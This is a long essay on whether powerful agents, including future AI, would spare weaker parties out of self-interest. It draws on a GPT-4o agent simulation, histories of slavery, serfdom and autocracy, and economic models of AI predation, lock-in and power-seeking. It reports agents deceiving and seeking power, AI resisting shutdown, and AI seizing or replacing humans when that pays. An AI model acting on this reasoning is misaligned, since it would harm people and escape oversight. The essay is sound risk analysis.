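If peace and fair dealing were useful for almost any goal, groups of capable agents should adopt them whatever their values. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant simulation, in which 25 agents based on GPT-4o live in a community with three factories. Each day the agents choose where to work, and those at the same factory split its output equally. An agent that can't pay for its daily needs dies. Agents can talk, give each other resources or attack each other, so unlike players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they can get rid of one another.

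Food is scarce from the start. Together the agents need about 25 units a day, but by the paper's production formula they would produce about 17 if they spread themselves evenly across the factories. Each agent starts with seven to nine units saved, which gives them some time to adjust.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values and kept the rest of the setup the same. Removing benevolence or concern for security made the population collapse quickly, and strengthening either one kept it more stable. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population low. The community's survival fell sharply when about a quarter of the agents lacked benevolence. The harm from power-seeking rose abruptly only when about three-quarters of the agents had been given a strong desire for power. The researchers also observed deception and attempts to gain power among individual agents.

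Every agent needed to eat, and the community's collapse was bad for nearly all of them. Yet the agents without benevolence did not act as if they had it, which is evidence against the idea that self-interest reliably substitutes for concern for others. GPT-4o may have planned too poorly to foresee the consequences of its actions, and its agents remembered only the last few days. When told not to care about others, it may also have been imitating selfish characters from fiction. A stronger test would give today's best models the same selfish goal, a long memory and the power to take everything, then vary only how long they expected the community to last.

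## How long unequal regimes have lasted and what ended them

Simulated communities can collapse within days, while the history of real unequal societies covers centuries. We can use that history to test the optimists' claim that, over a long enough future, the losses from extraction outweigh the gains. The argument works only if extraction causes the failure and the failure comes soon enough to matter to whoever decides how much to take.

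### How close elites came to taking everything

A very poor society can't be very unequal, because people who get too little to live on die. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson used this limit to estimate how much past elites took compared with how much they could have taken. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has all the income.

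Suppose average income is α times subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, and a tiny elite leaves everyone else exactly at subsistence. Out of every α units of income, about 1 keeps people alive and α − 1 goes to the elite. With such a small elite, the Gini coefficient is roughly equal to the elite's share of income, so its highest possible value is about

(α − 1)/α.

This is 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.9 at α = 10. In an example from the paper, 99 workers need 10 units each and one person takes the rest. If total income is 1,050, that person gets 60 and the Gini is about 0.05. If total income rises to 2,000, that person can take 1,010, which raises the Gini to about 0.5 even though the workers are no poorer.

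The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by this maximum. In the Roman Empire in AD 14, average income was about 2.1 times subsistence, so the maximum was about 0.53. The estimated Gini was 0.39, which gives a ratio of 75%. That is close to the average of 76.8% across 28 preindustrial societies, from Rome to British India in 1947.

For example, suppose a society's average income is twice subsistence, and everyone outside a tiny elite has the same income while the elite takes the rest. At a ratio of 76.8%, people outside the elite would live on only about 1.23 times subsistence.

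The ratio was about 100% in the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927, and higher in Mughal India in 1750 and in New Spain, a colony centered on Mexico, around 1790. The paper counts all four as colonies, although the Mughal emperors lived in India. A ratio above 100% may come from measurement error, or it may mean that some people were living below subsistence, which people cannot survive for long.

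These estimates are rough. Most come from social tables, which list a society's classes and their approximate sizes and incomes, and the tables for China and New Spain have only three classes. The ratio also doesn't show how people became rich, since a merchant's profits raise it just as a lord's dues do. And it can fall without an elite becoming more generous. Modern countries in the same places have an average ratio of 44%, but their average Gini is 0.41, not much below the preindustrial average of 0.46. The ratio fell mostly because these countries grew richer, which raised the maximum.

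Milanovic (2018), in *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies*, expanded the sample to 41 social tables and again found that elites in colonies were more extractive. Extraction ratios were lower in densely populated countries, perhaps because a ruler surrounded by people has more reason to fear them. In *What's with population density?*, Milanovic gives the example of Louis XIV, who moved his court to Versailles after the Fronde revolts. The causation could also run the other way, since a lenient ruler leaves people more to live on, which lets the population grow.

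### A ruler, a regime and a social order

The western half of the Roman Empire lasted more than 450 years after AD 14, under dozens of emperors. How long an unequal society lasts therefore depends on whether one measures the ruler, the regime or the social order. A regime is a set of rules about who can lead and whose interests count, and a social order is the lasting division between those who own or command and those who work for them.

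*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) records 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 5% of monarchs lost power each year, compared with 16% to 20% of leaders in military regimes. About 2% of monarchies ended each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. If these rates stayed constant, a monarchy would last 50 years on average and a military regime less than eight.

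When a regime ends, another of the same kind often replaces it. More than half of regime breakdowns led to a new autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. According to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 1,900 regimes, the most common endings were coups and changes guided by people already in power. Insiders who take over in this way can leave the social order unchanged.

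In Bolivia, an unequal social order outlasted many regimes. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?* counts 43 regime changes there since independence in 1825, or one every four and a half years on average. Yet landowners kept demanding unpaid labor from Indigenous peasants until the revolution of 1952. A landowning family could reasonably expect to keep its estate for generations, even though presidents had very short horizons.

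States lasted longer before modern times. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied methods used to study human lifespans to hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply during its first two centuries and then leveled off. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Timothy Kohler, one of the researchers, says that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

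We would expect this pattern if extraction slowly weakened states. The study lists growing inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes, alongside environmental damage and increasing complexity, but does not establish which matter. However, *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* warns that historical datasets may overrepresent long-lived states. If many short-lived states are missing, young states will look safer than they were, which could exaggerate the increase in risk with age.

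Even if extraction shortens a state's life, a ruler may not care. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, a review of Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, quotes Kemp's estimate that the average state lasted 326 years. Suppose a dynasty could take more from its subjects, but doing so would halve that expected life. If the dynasty discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a constant risk of collapse, it gains as long as its income rises by more than about 9%, because most of what it loses is too far away to be worth much today. An agent that discounted the future at only 0.1% a year would need about 75% more income to accept the same risk. Slow decay could therefore restrain an extremely patient machine even though it would hardly affect a human dynasty.

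### Does inequality shorten a society's life?

Kemp thinks that states based on domination, which he calls Goliaths, create the conditions for their own collapse. Stanford University (2026) reports his view that entrenched inequality is the one feature they share before they collapse. He draws on the historian Peter Turchin, who argues that societies tend to collapse when elites compete with one another and the gap between rich and poor widens.

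If nearly all large premodern states were very unequal, those that collapsed would have been unequal whether or not inequality caused their collapse. Testing whether it did requires comparing more and less unequal societies.

Archaeologists have compared how unequal settlements were with how long they lasted, using differences in house size to estimate inequality. In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found that more unequal settlements lasted slightly longer than others in their region. The link was weak, and they don't think inequality caused settlements to last longer. Larger settlements at the top of a network of towns and villages tended to be both more unequal and longer-lasting, perhaps because they could draw food and wealth from the countryside in hard times. Inequality at a given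 time was not strongly related to how soon people abandoned a site afterward.

In *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) also found that settlements with larger differences in wealth lasted longer. But a settlement can survive several changes of government, so neither study measures how long a particular elite stayed in control. Lawrence and colleagues also could not tell whether large centers survived at the expense of surrounding villages.

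Concentrated political power may be more harmful than unequal wealth. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* notes earlier findings that settlements with more unequal political leadership tended to be slightly shorter-lived. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that cities in Mesoamerica lasted longer when their government was more collective, and they point to Athens, Teotihuacan, Monte Albán and Mohenjo-daro as large, long-lived cities with relatively equal housing. (Athens also had many slaves, whose position house sizes may not capture.)

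In 2020, the archaeologist Richard Blanton and colleagues compared 30 premodern states and found that those with better government, including fairer taxation and more public services, lasted somewhat longer on average. Their collapses were more severe, however, because people had come to depend on the services. Using modern data, Acemoglu, Robinson and two coauthors estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years.

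These results suggest that sharing power is good for a society, and perhaps for its survival. They don't imply that a ruler would gain by sharing it, since he may not be among the people who benefit from a richer democracy. Sharing only some power can also be unstable. *Institutional Characteristics and Regime Survival* (Nygård and Knutsen, 2015) discusses why semi-democracies are less durable than either democracies or autocracies. Its example is Mobutu, who legalized opposition parties in Zaire in 1991 when his hold on power was weakening, then reversed the reforms a couple of years later after securing the army's support.

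### Sparta's helots

Averages can hide why a particular order survived or ended. Sparta is one of the best-known unequal regimes. It conquered neighboring Messenia in the eighth and seventh centuries BC and forced the Messenians to farm for Spartan citizens. They and other forced workers nearer to Sparta were called helots. The poet Tyrtaeus wrote that the Messenians had to give their masters half of what the land produced.

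The helots greatly outnumbered the citizens, and the Spartans organized much of their society around controlling them. Citizens could train for war full-time only because helots fed them. According to Plutarch, who credits Aristotle, Spartan officials declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not bring religious guilt. Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited helots to claim freedom for their service in war, chose about 2,000 and secretly killed them, reasoning that the boldest would be the most likely to rebel.

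The villagers eventually took up arms, as Waser would have predicted. Helots revolted after an earthquake in about 464 BC and held out on a mountain for years, but the rebels went into exile and Sparta kept Messenia. The Messenians became free only about a century later, when a Theban army defeated Sparta and invaded its territory. By then the system had lasted some three centuries. Closer to Sparta, helotage continued into the second century BC.

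Sparta's decline gives the optimists some support. The number of adult male citizens fell from perhaps 8,000 in 480 BC to well under 2,000 by the time of the Theban victory. As a few families accumulated land, poorer Spartans could no longer pay their share of the communal meals and lost full citizenship. Greed weakened the regime, but it did so through inequality among the masters. The decline also took more than a century, and Sparta gave up the helots it had conquered only when an outside enemy forced it to.

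### Slavery and the price of a replacement

A slaveholder in the Americas could own someone for life, sell that person or leave them to his children. Few people have ever had a longer or more complete stake in someone else's work. Enslaved people were still not safe, so such a stake does not reliably protect the people who do the work.

Whether it pays an owner to keep people alive depends on what a replacement costs. Suppose an enslaved worker earns the owner 10 a year under milder treatment and 12 a year under harsher treatment, but harsher treatment raises the yearly risk of death from 3% to 8%. If a replacement costs P, the owner's average yearly profit per worker is

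10 − 0.03P with milder treatment, and 12 − 0.08P with harsher treatment.

The harsher treatment is more profitable when P is below 40. The discount factor does not appear in this comparison because the owner plans to keep the number of workers constant. Even an owner with a very long horizon can therefore profit from treatment that shortens the lives of the people he owns.

The history of the Americas roughly fits this calculation. According to estimates from the SlaveVoyages database, about 2.3 million Africans arrived in the British Caribbean, but only about 665,000 enslaved people lived there in 1834. Fewer than 400,000 arrived directly in mainland North America, but nearly 4 million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. Caribbean planters openly discussed whether it was cheaper to buy adults from slave ships or to raise children, and many preferred to buy.

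Britain's abolition of the slave trade in 1807 provides a better test, because it cut off the supply of captives from Africa while the plantations stayed the same. Planters had more reason to keep people alive, and some offered rewards to mothers and midwives. But the historian Barry Higman estimated that the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834. Some of this decline came from owners freeing people and from the aging of a population that had included many adults bought from ships. Still, most sugar plantations remained unsafe to live on, even though enslaved people had become more expensive to replace.

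The price of replacing an enslaved person explains only part of the difference between the Caribbean and North America, because work and disease also mattered. In North America, births among enslaved people exceeded deaths well before the United States banned slave imports in 1808. But the historian Michael Tadman found that in Louisiana's sugar districts, deaths exceeded births even in the nineteenth century. Planters there bought replacements, mostly young men, from other states.

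Slave owners in the United States had a lifelong stake in enslaved children, but they fed people best when the food produced an immediate return. Using height records, the economic historian Richard Steckel found that young enslaved children were extremely short, which suggests very poor nutrition. They died at about twice the rate of children in the general population. Teenagers then grew unusually fast, at about the age when they began to do more work and received more food.

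Slavery in the Americas lasted from the early sixteenth century until Brazil abolished it in 1888. Lack of profit did not end it. In 1860, prices for enslaved people in the American South were near their peak, which means buyers expected slavery to continue. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain abolished slavery largely because its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline, but Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable when Britain ended the slave trade.

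Slavery ended in very different ways. In Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791. Britain passed its abolition act in 1833, after a long public campaign and a major revolt in Jamaica. It paid the owners £20 million and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. In the United States, the owners' long-term thinking contributed to abolition. Southern leaders seceded largely to protect slavery's future, and the war that followed ended slavery.

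### Russian serfdom

Russia's law code of 1649 allowed landowners to recover runaway peasants however long ago they had fled. This completed the peasants' legal bondage, which lasted until 1861. About 23 million people were privately owned serfs at that time. Pugachev's rebellion of the 1770s spread across a large area, but the army crushed it and serfdom continued for almost another 90 years.

Serfdom was bad for Russia as a whole. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared provinces with different shares of serfs and found that emancipation led to higher farm productivity, more industry and taller peasants. But Evsey Domar and Mark Machina concluded from estate prices that owning serfs was still profitable in most regions shortly before emancipation in 1861. Landowners received the income while most of the damage fell on others, so they had little reason to end serfdom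 even if they planned far ahead.

The tsars had a much broader stake in the country's output than the nobles did, so by Olson's reasoning they should have wanted serfdom to end. But they depended on nobles to staff the army and govern the countryside. Alexander II acted only after Russia's defeat in the Crimean War, and he told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than wait for it to end from below. Even then, the government protected the landowners by making former serfs pay for their land in installments over 49 years.

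### War, revolution, collapse and plague

Defeat in war or a violent uprising contributed to most of these endings. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more generally that large reductions in inequality have nearly always followed one of four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilized whole populations, revolutions that transformed society, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics.

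Mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague each reduce inequality differently. Mass war destroys capital and leads governments to tax the rich heavily. In Japan, the top 1% received 19.9% of reported income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945. Communist revolutionaries seized land and businesses, and millions of people died as a result. When a state collapses, the elite loses the taxes and offices that made it rich. Kilian's review cites an example from Kemp, that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Plague makes workers scarce, so they can demand higher wages. English laborers' real wages roughly doubled in the century after the Black Death, even though the government tried to hold wages down by law.

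According to Scheidel, though, most wars and peasant revolts left inequality much as it was. A shortage of workers could also make lords more oppressive, as in much of eastern Europe, where landowners responded in the following centuries by tying peasants to the land. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1629–1631 killed around a third of the people in northern Italy without a comparable reduction in inequality, partly because rich families had by then changed how they passed on property so that an epidemic would not break up their estates.

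Critics reply that Scheidel underestimates how much peaceful change has reduced inequality. Sweden became one of the world's most equal countries in the twentieth century without fighting in either world war, although Scheidel points out that the wars still led it to mobilize and raise taxes. Income inequality also fell in most Latin American countries during the 2000s without a major war or revolution. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth in Western countries became more equal over the past century mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions rather than because wars and taxes destroyed large fortunes.

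The critics have a good case for the past century, but peaceful leveling came mostly in countries where workers could vote, organize and earn more as the economy grew, so it is encouraging for people who already have some power. Neither account includes many examples of a secure elite giving up its advantages because it had thought carefully about the distant future.

### Which endings could technology remove?

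The unequal regimes of the past lasted a long time but eventually fell. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that future regimes may not. It examines whether an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. The argument also applies to good goals, since people could use the same methods to preserve democracy or basic rights.

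Forethought discusses four things that have destabilized states: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, new technologies that favor new values, and rebellion. AI systems don't age, and copies in many places would survive an accident or assassination. A dominant institution would have no foreign rival to invade it, and could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent one from emerging. It could replace the soldiers and officials who might join a revolt. New inventions would be unlikely to help a powerless group overtake an institution that already controlled most resources and had as many loyal AI systems as it needed.

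Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most lose power in other ways. Removing several threats together would have a much larger effect. For a dictator with a 3% annual chance of dying naturally and a 15% annual chance of losing power to rivals, ending natural death would extend his expected rule from about 5.6 years to 6.7. If automated police had already reduced the risk from rivals to 0.5%, ending natural death would extend it from about 29 years to 200.

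Succession can also matter more than it does on average. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands dies. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

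An institution also has to keep its goals from changing. Preserving the information that describes them is the easier part, because computers can store several copies and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Storing copies in different places also protects against local disasters.

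Preserving how an AI system interprets its goals is harder. The system has to keep learning in order to act competently, and what it learns might change its values. Forethought suggests restarting systems often from a tested state and having less experienced copies check the more experienced ones. For difficult decisions, the institution could brief many copies in different ways and compare their judgments. If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could forbid its systems to consider it, or even halt philosophical and technological progress.

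Forethought acknowledges several weaknesses in this case. Nobody yet knows how to align AGI reliably with a chosen goal, and Forethought can't rule out every source of drift. It thinks an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, and is most confident about a stagnant civilization on Earth lasting millions of years. Contact with a more powerful alien civilization could end even a dominant institution. If careful moral reflection leads very different minds to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve a wide range of values. Such convergence would support the optimists if the shared conclusions were kind, but the kindness would come from a change in final goals rather than from self-interest.

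The argument also assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. Forethought claims only that people could build one if most of the world's powers agreed to, not that they will. While rivals remain, an outside attack like the one that freed the Messenians is still possible. Insiders have also often ended regimes, and the people who control an institution's AI systems could divert them to a new purpose before its goals were secure. Forethought replies that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries.

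## What happens when the stronger party does not need the weaker party's output

Sparta's citizens ate food that helots grew, Caribbean planters sold sugar that enslaved people cut, and the tsars filled their armies with peasants. All of them depended on people they treated terribly. An advanced AI system might not need people in this way. If machines can build, power and guard other machines, it loses little when people strike, flee or produce less.

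### Thompson's paperclip maker

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses an economic model to argue that people could avoid the worst outcomes even if a superintelligence gave no weight to their welfare. In the model, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step.

At first, governments can still punish the AI. It buys zinc instead of stealing it if it expects governments to punish theft, and they will do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If the AI steals zinc worth 10 and cutting off its electricity would cost people 15, governments do not punish the theft.

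In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI takes too little to drive them away. This protection fails if the AIs cooperate, like lords who return one another's runaways.

In the third case a single AI controls everything, and nobody can leave. It is now in the position of Olson's settled ruler. Let S be what it gets by taking everything at once, s what it gets in each later period from people who no longer have a reason to produce much, and T what it could collect each period as a steady tax. The AI taxes people if

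T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. If the AI takes everything, it gets an extra 60 now but loses 30 in every later period, so it prefers to tax when δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people would invest more, though nobody could hold it to that promise.

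Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, drawing on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to survive, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants them to produce more. Suppose ignoring people is worth 20 to the AI, and trading with them is worth 25 but only after a delay. The AI pays in advance if it values a delayed payoff at least 80% as much as an immediate one.

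Thompson concludes that an AI will engage in full predation only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. But the AI in his last case can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, whereas an AI that could seize all the world's zinc could presumably also force people to mine it.

Thompson concedes that his reasoning about taxation also describes a rational slave-owner. An AI that reasoned this way would provide food, health care and education if they increased what it could extract. He says this would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty", but it wouldn't protect them when cruelty was profitable. Caribbean planters often found it profitable to work enslaved people to death when replacements were cheap.

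### When replacing people pays

Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, so the AI always earns more in later periods if it has spared people. That assumption makes sense if the AI needs their work. But people also take up land and energy that the AI could use in other ways.

Suppose the stronger party collects 40 per period in taxes from a population. The same land and energy would yield 50 per period without the people, but removing them would have a one-time cost of 300.

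| Discount factor, δ | Value of keeping people | Value of replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

Replacing people brings in an extra 10 a period, which is worth more than 300 only if δ is above about 0.97. If the two illustrations describe the same AI, people are safest when it is moderately patient, because it plunders them when δ is below 0.67, taxes them when δ is between 0.67 and 0.97, and removes them when δ is higher.

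This reversal depends on the land yielding more without people. If it would yield only 39 without them, even a perfectly patient AI would keep them. Patience gives more weight to whichever arrangement yields more in the long run, so the outcome depends on how valuable human work is compared with the best other use of the same resources.

Technology can change that comparison. If the land would yield 30 without people today, and that yield grows by 2% a period, it will pass 40 after 15 periods. A far-sighted AI might look after people well while it builds the machines that will replace them, just as Olson's rancher protects his cattle only until he finds a better use for the pasture.

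### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle behind Hall's example of widgets and doohickeys. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to make. Thompson suggests that an AI might be better than people at mining zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering.

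*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, gives an example measured in energy. You can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you trade the AI a video for two hamburgers, you get two hamburgers for the energy you would have used to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

Both sides gain from the trade, but the AI gains very little. It saves 10 joules, while you spend 10,000 joules making the video, which is enough energy for the AI to make 500 videos. The AI would therefore gain about a thousand times as much by taking your energy as by trading with you. Hall's example leaves out this comparison.

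In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labor of the people living there wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. He adds that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labor remains available, even if it produces less than its upkeep costs. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work.

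Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Suppose you need 20 a day to live, and a machine can do your job for 5 a day in electricity and equipment. An employer will pay you at most 5. You and the employer may both be better off if you take the job, but you still can't live on your wages.

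Thompson's argument is strongest if computing power stays scarce, because an AI that mined zinc would have to give up some interstellar engineering. If it can build another computer for 5 a day, it can do both. People may always prefer other people for some work, such as sports and companionship, but those jobs need customers with money.

Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. Yudkowsky explains that someone will buy a cookie for $77 only if they value it at more than $77 and can't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, a bribe would have to be something the AI can't get for less elsewhere or simply take.

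### Places an agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, partly to test Waser's and Hall's claim that intelligent agents will find cooperation useful. The model divides the world into separate regions. The agent scores the final state of each region, and its success is the sum of these scores. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects this total.

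Some plans yield more resources than they use. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later generate more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch" if it leaves the agent with no lasting loss of resources. Suppose an agent doesn't care about a region, but a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. They prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

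They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Changing a 0 to a 1 takes one unit of energy, which the agent can get only by permanently destroying another bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it destroys all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it turns nearly every bit it doesn't destroy into a 1, whatever the people living there would prefer.

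An agent in this model trades with people only while trade gains it more than force would. Space contains far more energy than Earth, but the agent can take both, so the energy in space is not enough reason for it to leave Earth alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. To show that an AI would leave people alone, one would have to argue that it would lose more than it gained by collecting this energy.

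The agent in this model judges a plan only by the final state of the world, so it is as patient as an agent can be, yet its patience doesn't protect the region it is indifferent to. But the model has no rivals who adapt to the agent's actions, and the agent never makes mistakes. The theorem also applies only if extra resources would help. An AI that could use only 20 units, as in one illustration of Shulman's analysis, would have no reason to take more.

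### How much the arguments about power establish

Philosophers disagree about whether such models predict how a real AI would behave. Gallow points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failing.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. When it has more options or makes a series of choices, it becomes somewhat more likely to do things that leave less to chance, keep its desires from changing, or allow more choices later. These tendencies differ from a bias toward survival or resources. For example, suppose the AI can either play Russian roulette, which gives it another choice if it survives, or take a safe option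 that gives it no further choice. Because it tends to keep later choices open, it is more likely to play.

Gallow reaches a different conclusion from Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly because the two papers rest on different assumptions about what an agent can want. The agent in the bit world cares only about results, while Gallow's agent can also care about its own actions. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi, for example, might not want to stop to take over the world, even if taking over would yield more digits.

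Gallow's result also counts against the optimists. If random desires are equally likely to favor either of two options, they are as likely to favor conquest as peace and fair dealing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power may help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that agents may therefore tend to pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires the last claim and that leading arguments don't establish it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

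Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They showed that for most ways of reassigning rewards among the outcomes an agent could reach, the agent does at least as well by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity.

He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it has many options inside. The theorem's reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there. If that seems absurd, counting options is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

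Thorstad argues that learning and training make some values much more likely than others. A well-raised person is unlikely to harm an old woman, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her cross the street. As evidence about AI, he reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider infecting everyone with tumors for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's stated values may not match its behavior.

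In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the view that agents tend to seek power. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of prospects. He proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer more power under several precise versions of this definition, but no such measure can rank every pair of options.

Which kind of power is more useful to an agent depends on what it wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one disaster will rule out the disaster, but an agent that wants a single outcome will raise its probability, because 25% is better than the 11% it would get by ruling out a different outcome.

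An agent with near-absolute power doesn't face this choice, because it can bring about almost anything. Tarsney therefore thinks the tendency to seek power is most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining such power. It is less useful when there are many comparable powers, because seeking power is then risky and takes a lot of resources. The argument that agents will seek power is therefore strongest where people would have the least leverage over them.

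These objections make catastrophe less certain, but they don't give an AI an instrumental reason to treat people well. Thorstad hopes it will learn to care about them for their own sake.

### Rulers who live on oil

Some human rulers already get most of their income without relying on their subjects' work. Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on taxes from merchants, who in 1938 pressed the emir into accepting an elected council. He dissolved it within months. According to the political scientist Jill Crystal, the merchants gave up most of their claim to political power in exchange for a share of the oil money once it arrived.

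Political scientists call the broader pattern the resource curse. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government with oil revenue can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Oil countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them less democratic anyway, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became less authoritarian.

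Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder democracy after nationalization. Their explanation makes sense, because oil can free a ruler from depending on his subjects only if he receives the money, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

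Oil-rich rulers often share a great deal of wealth. Gulf monarchies have given citizens free health care, subsidies and well-paid government jobs. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. The timing suggests the monarchy was paying for peace, as the elite does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Foreign workers, who make up most of the population in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, receive far less, and the government can deport them.

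### Governments that live on machines

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends this reasoning to AI. It argues that governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people if they earn their income from machines. Olson's ruler shows how this could happen. Suppose a school costs 10 and raises output by 40. A ruler who takes a third of output would collect about 13 more, so he builds it. If automation cuts the school's effect on output to 20, he would collect less than 7 more, so he doesn't build it, even though the country would still gain. If these figures stay the same each year, his choice doesn't depend on how long he expects to rule.

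*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control this way without any AI planning to take over. Companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, and governments would depend less on those workers' taxes. People would then have less money and influence to resist further changes. The paper describes similar pressures on culture, as machines produce more of what people read, watch and talk to.

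AI could make rulers less dependent on their subjects than oil has. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but a ruler still needs people to work as doctors, engineers and soldiers. Machines might do those jobs too, including putting down a revolt. And unlike oil, which eventually runs out, AI keeps improving.

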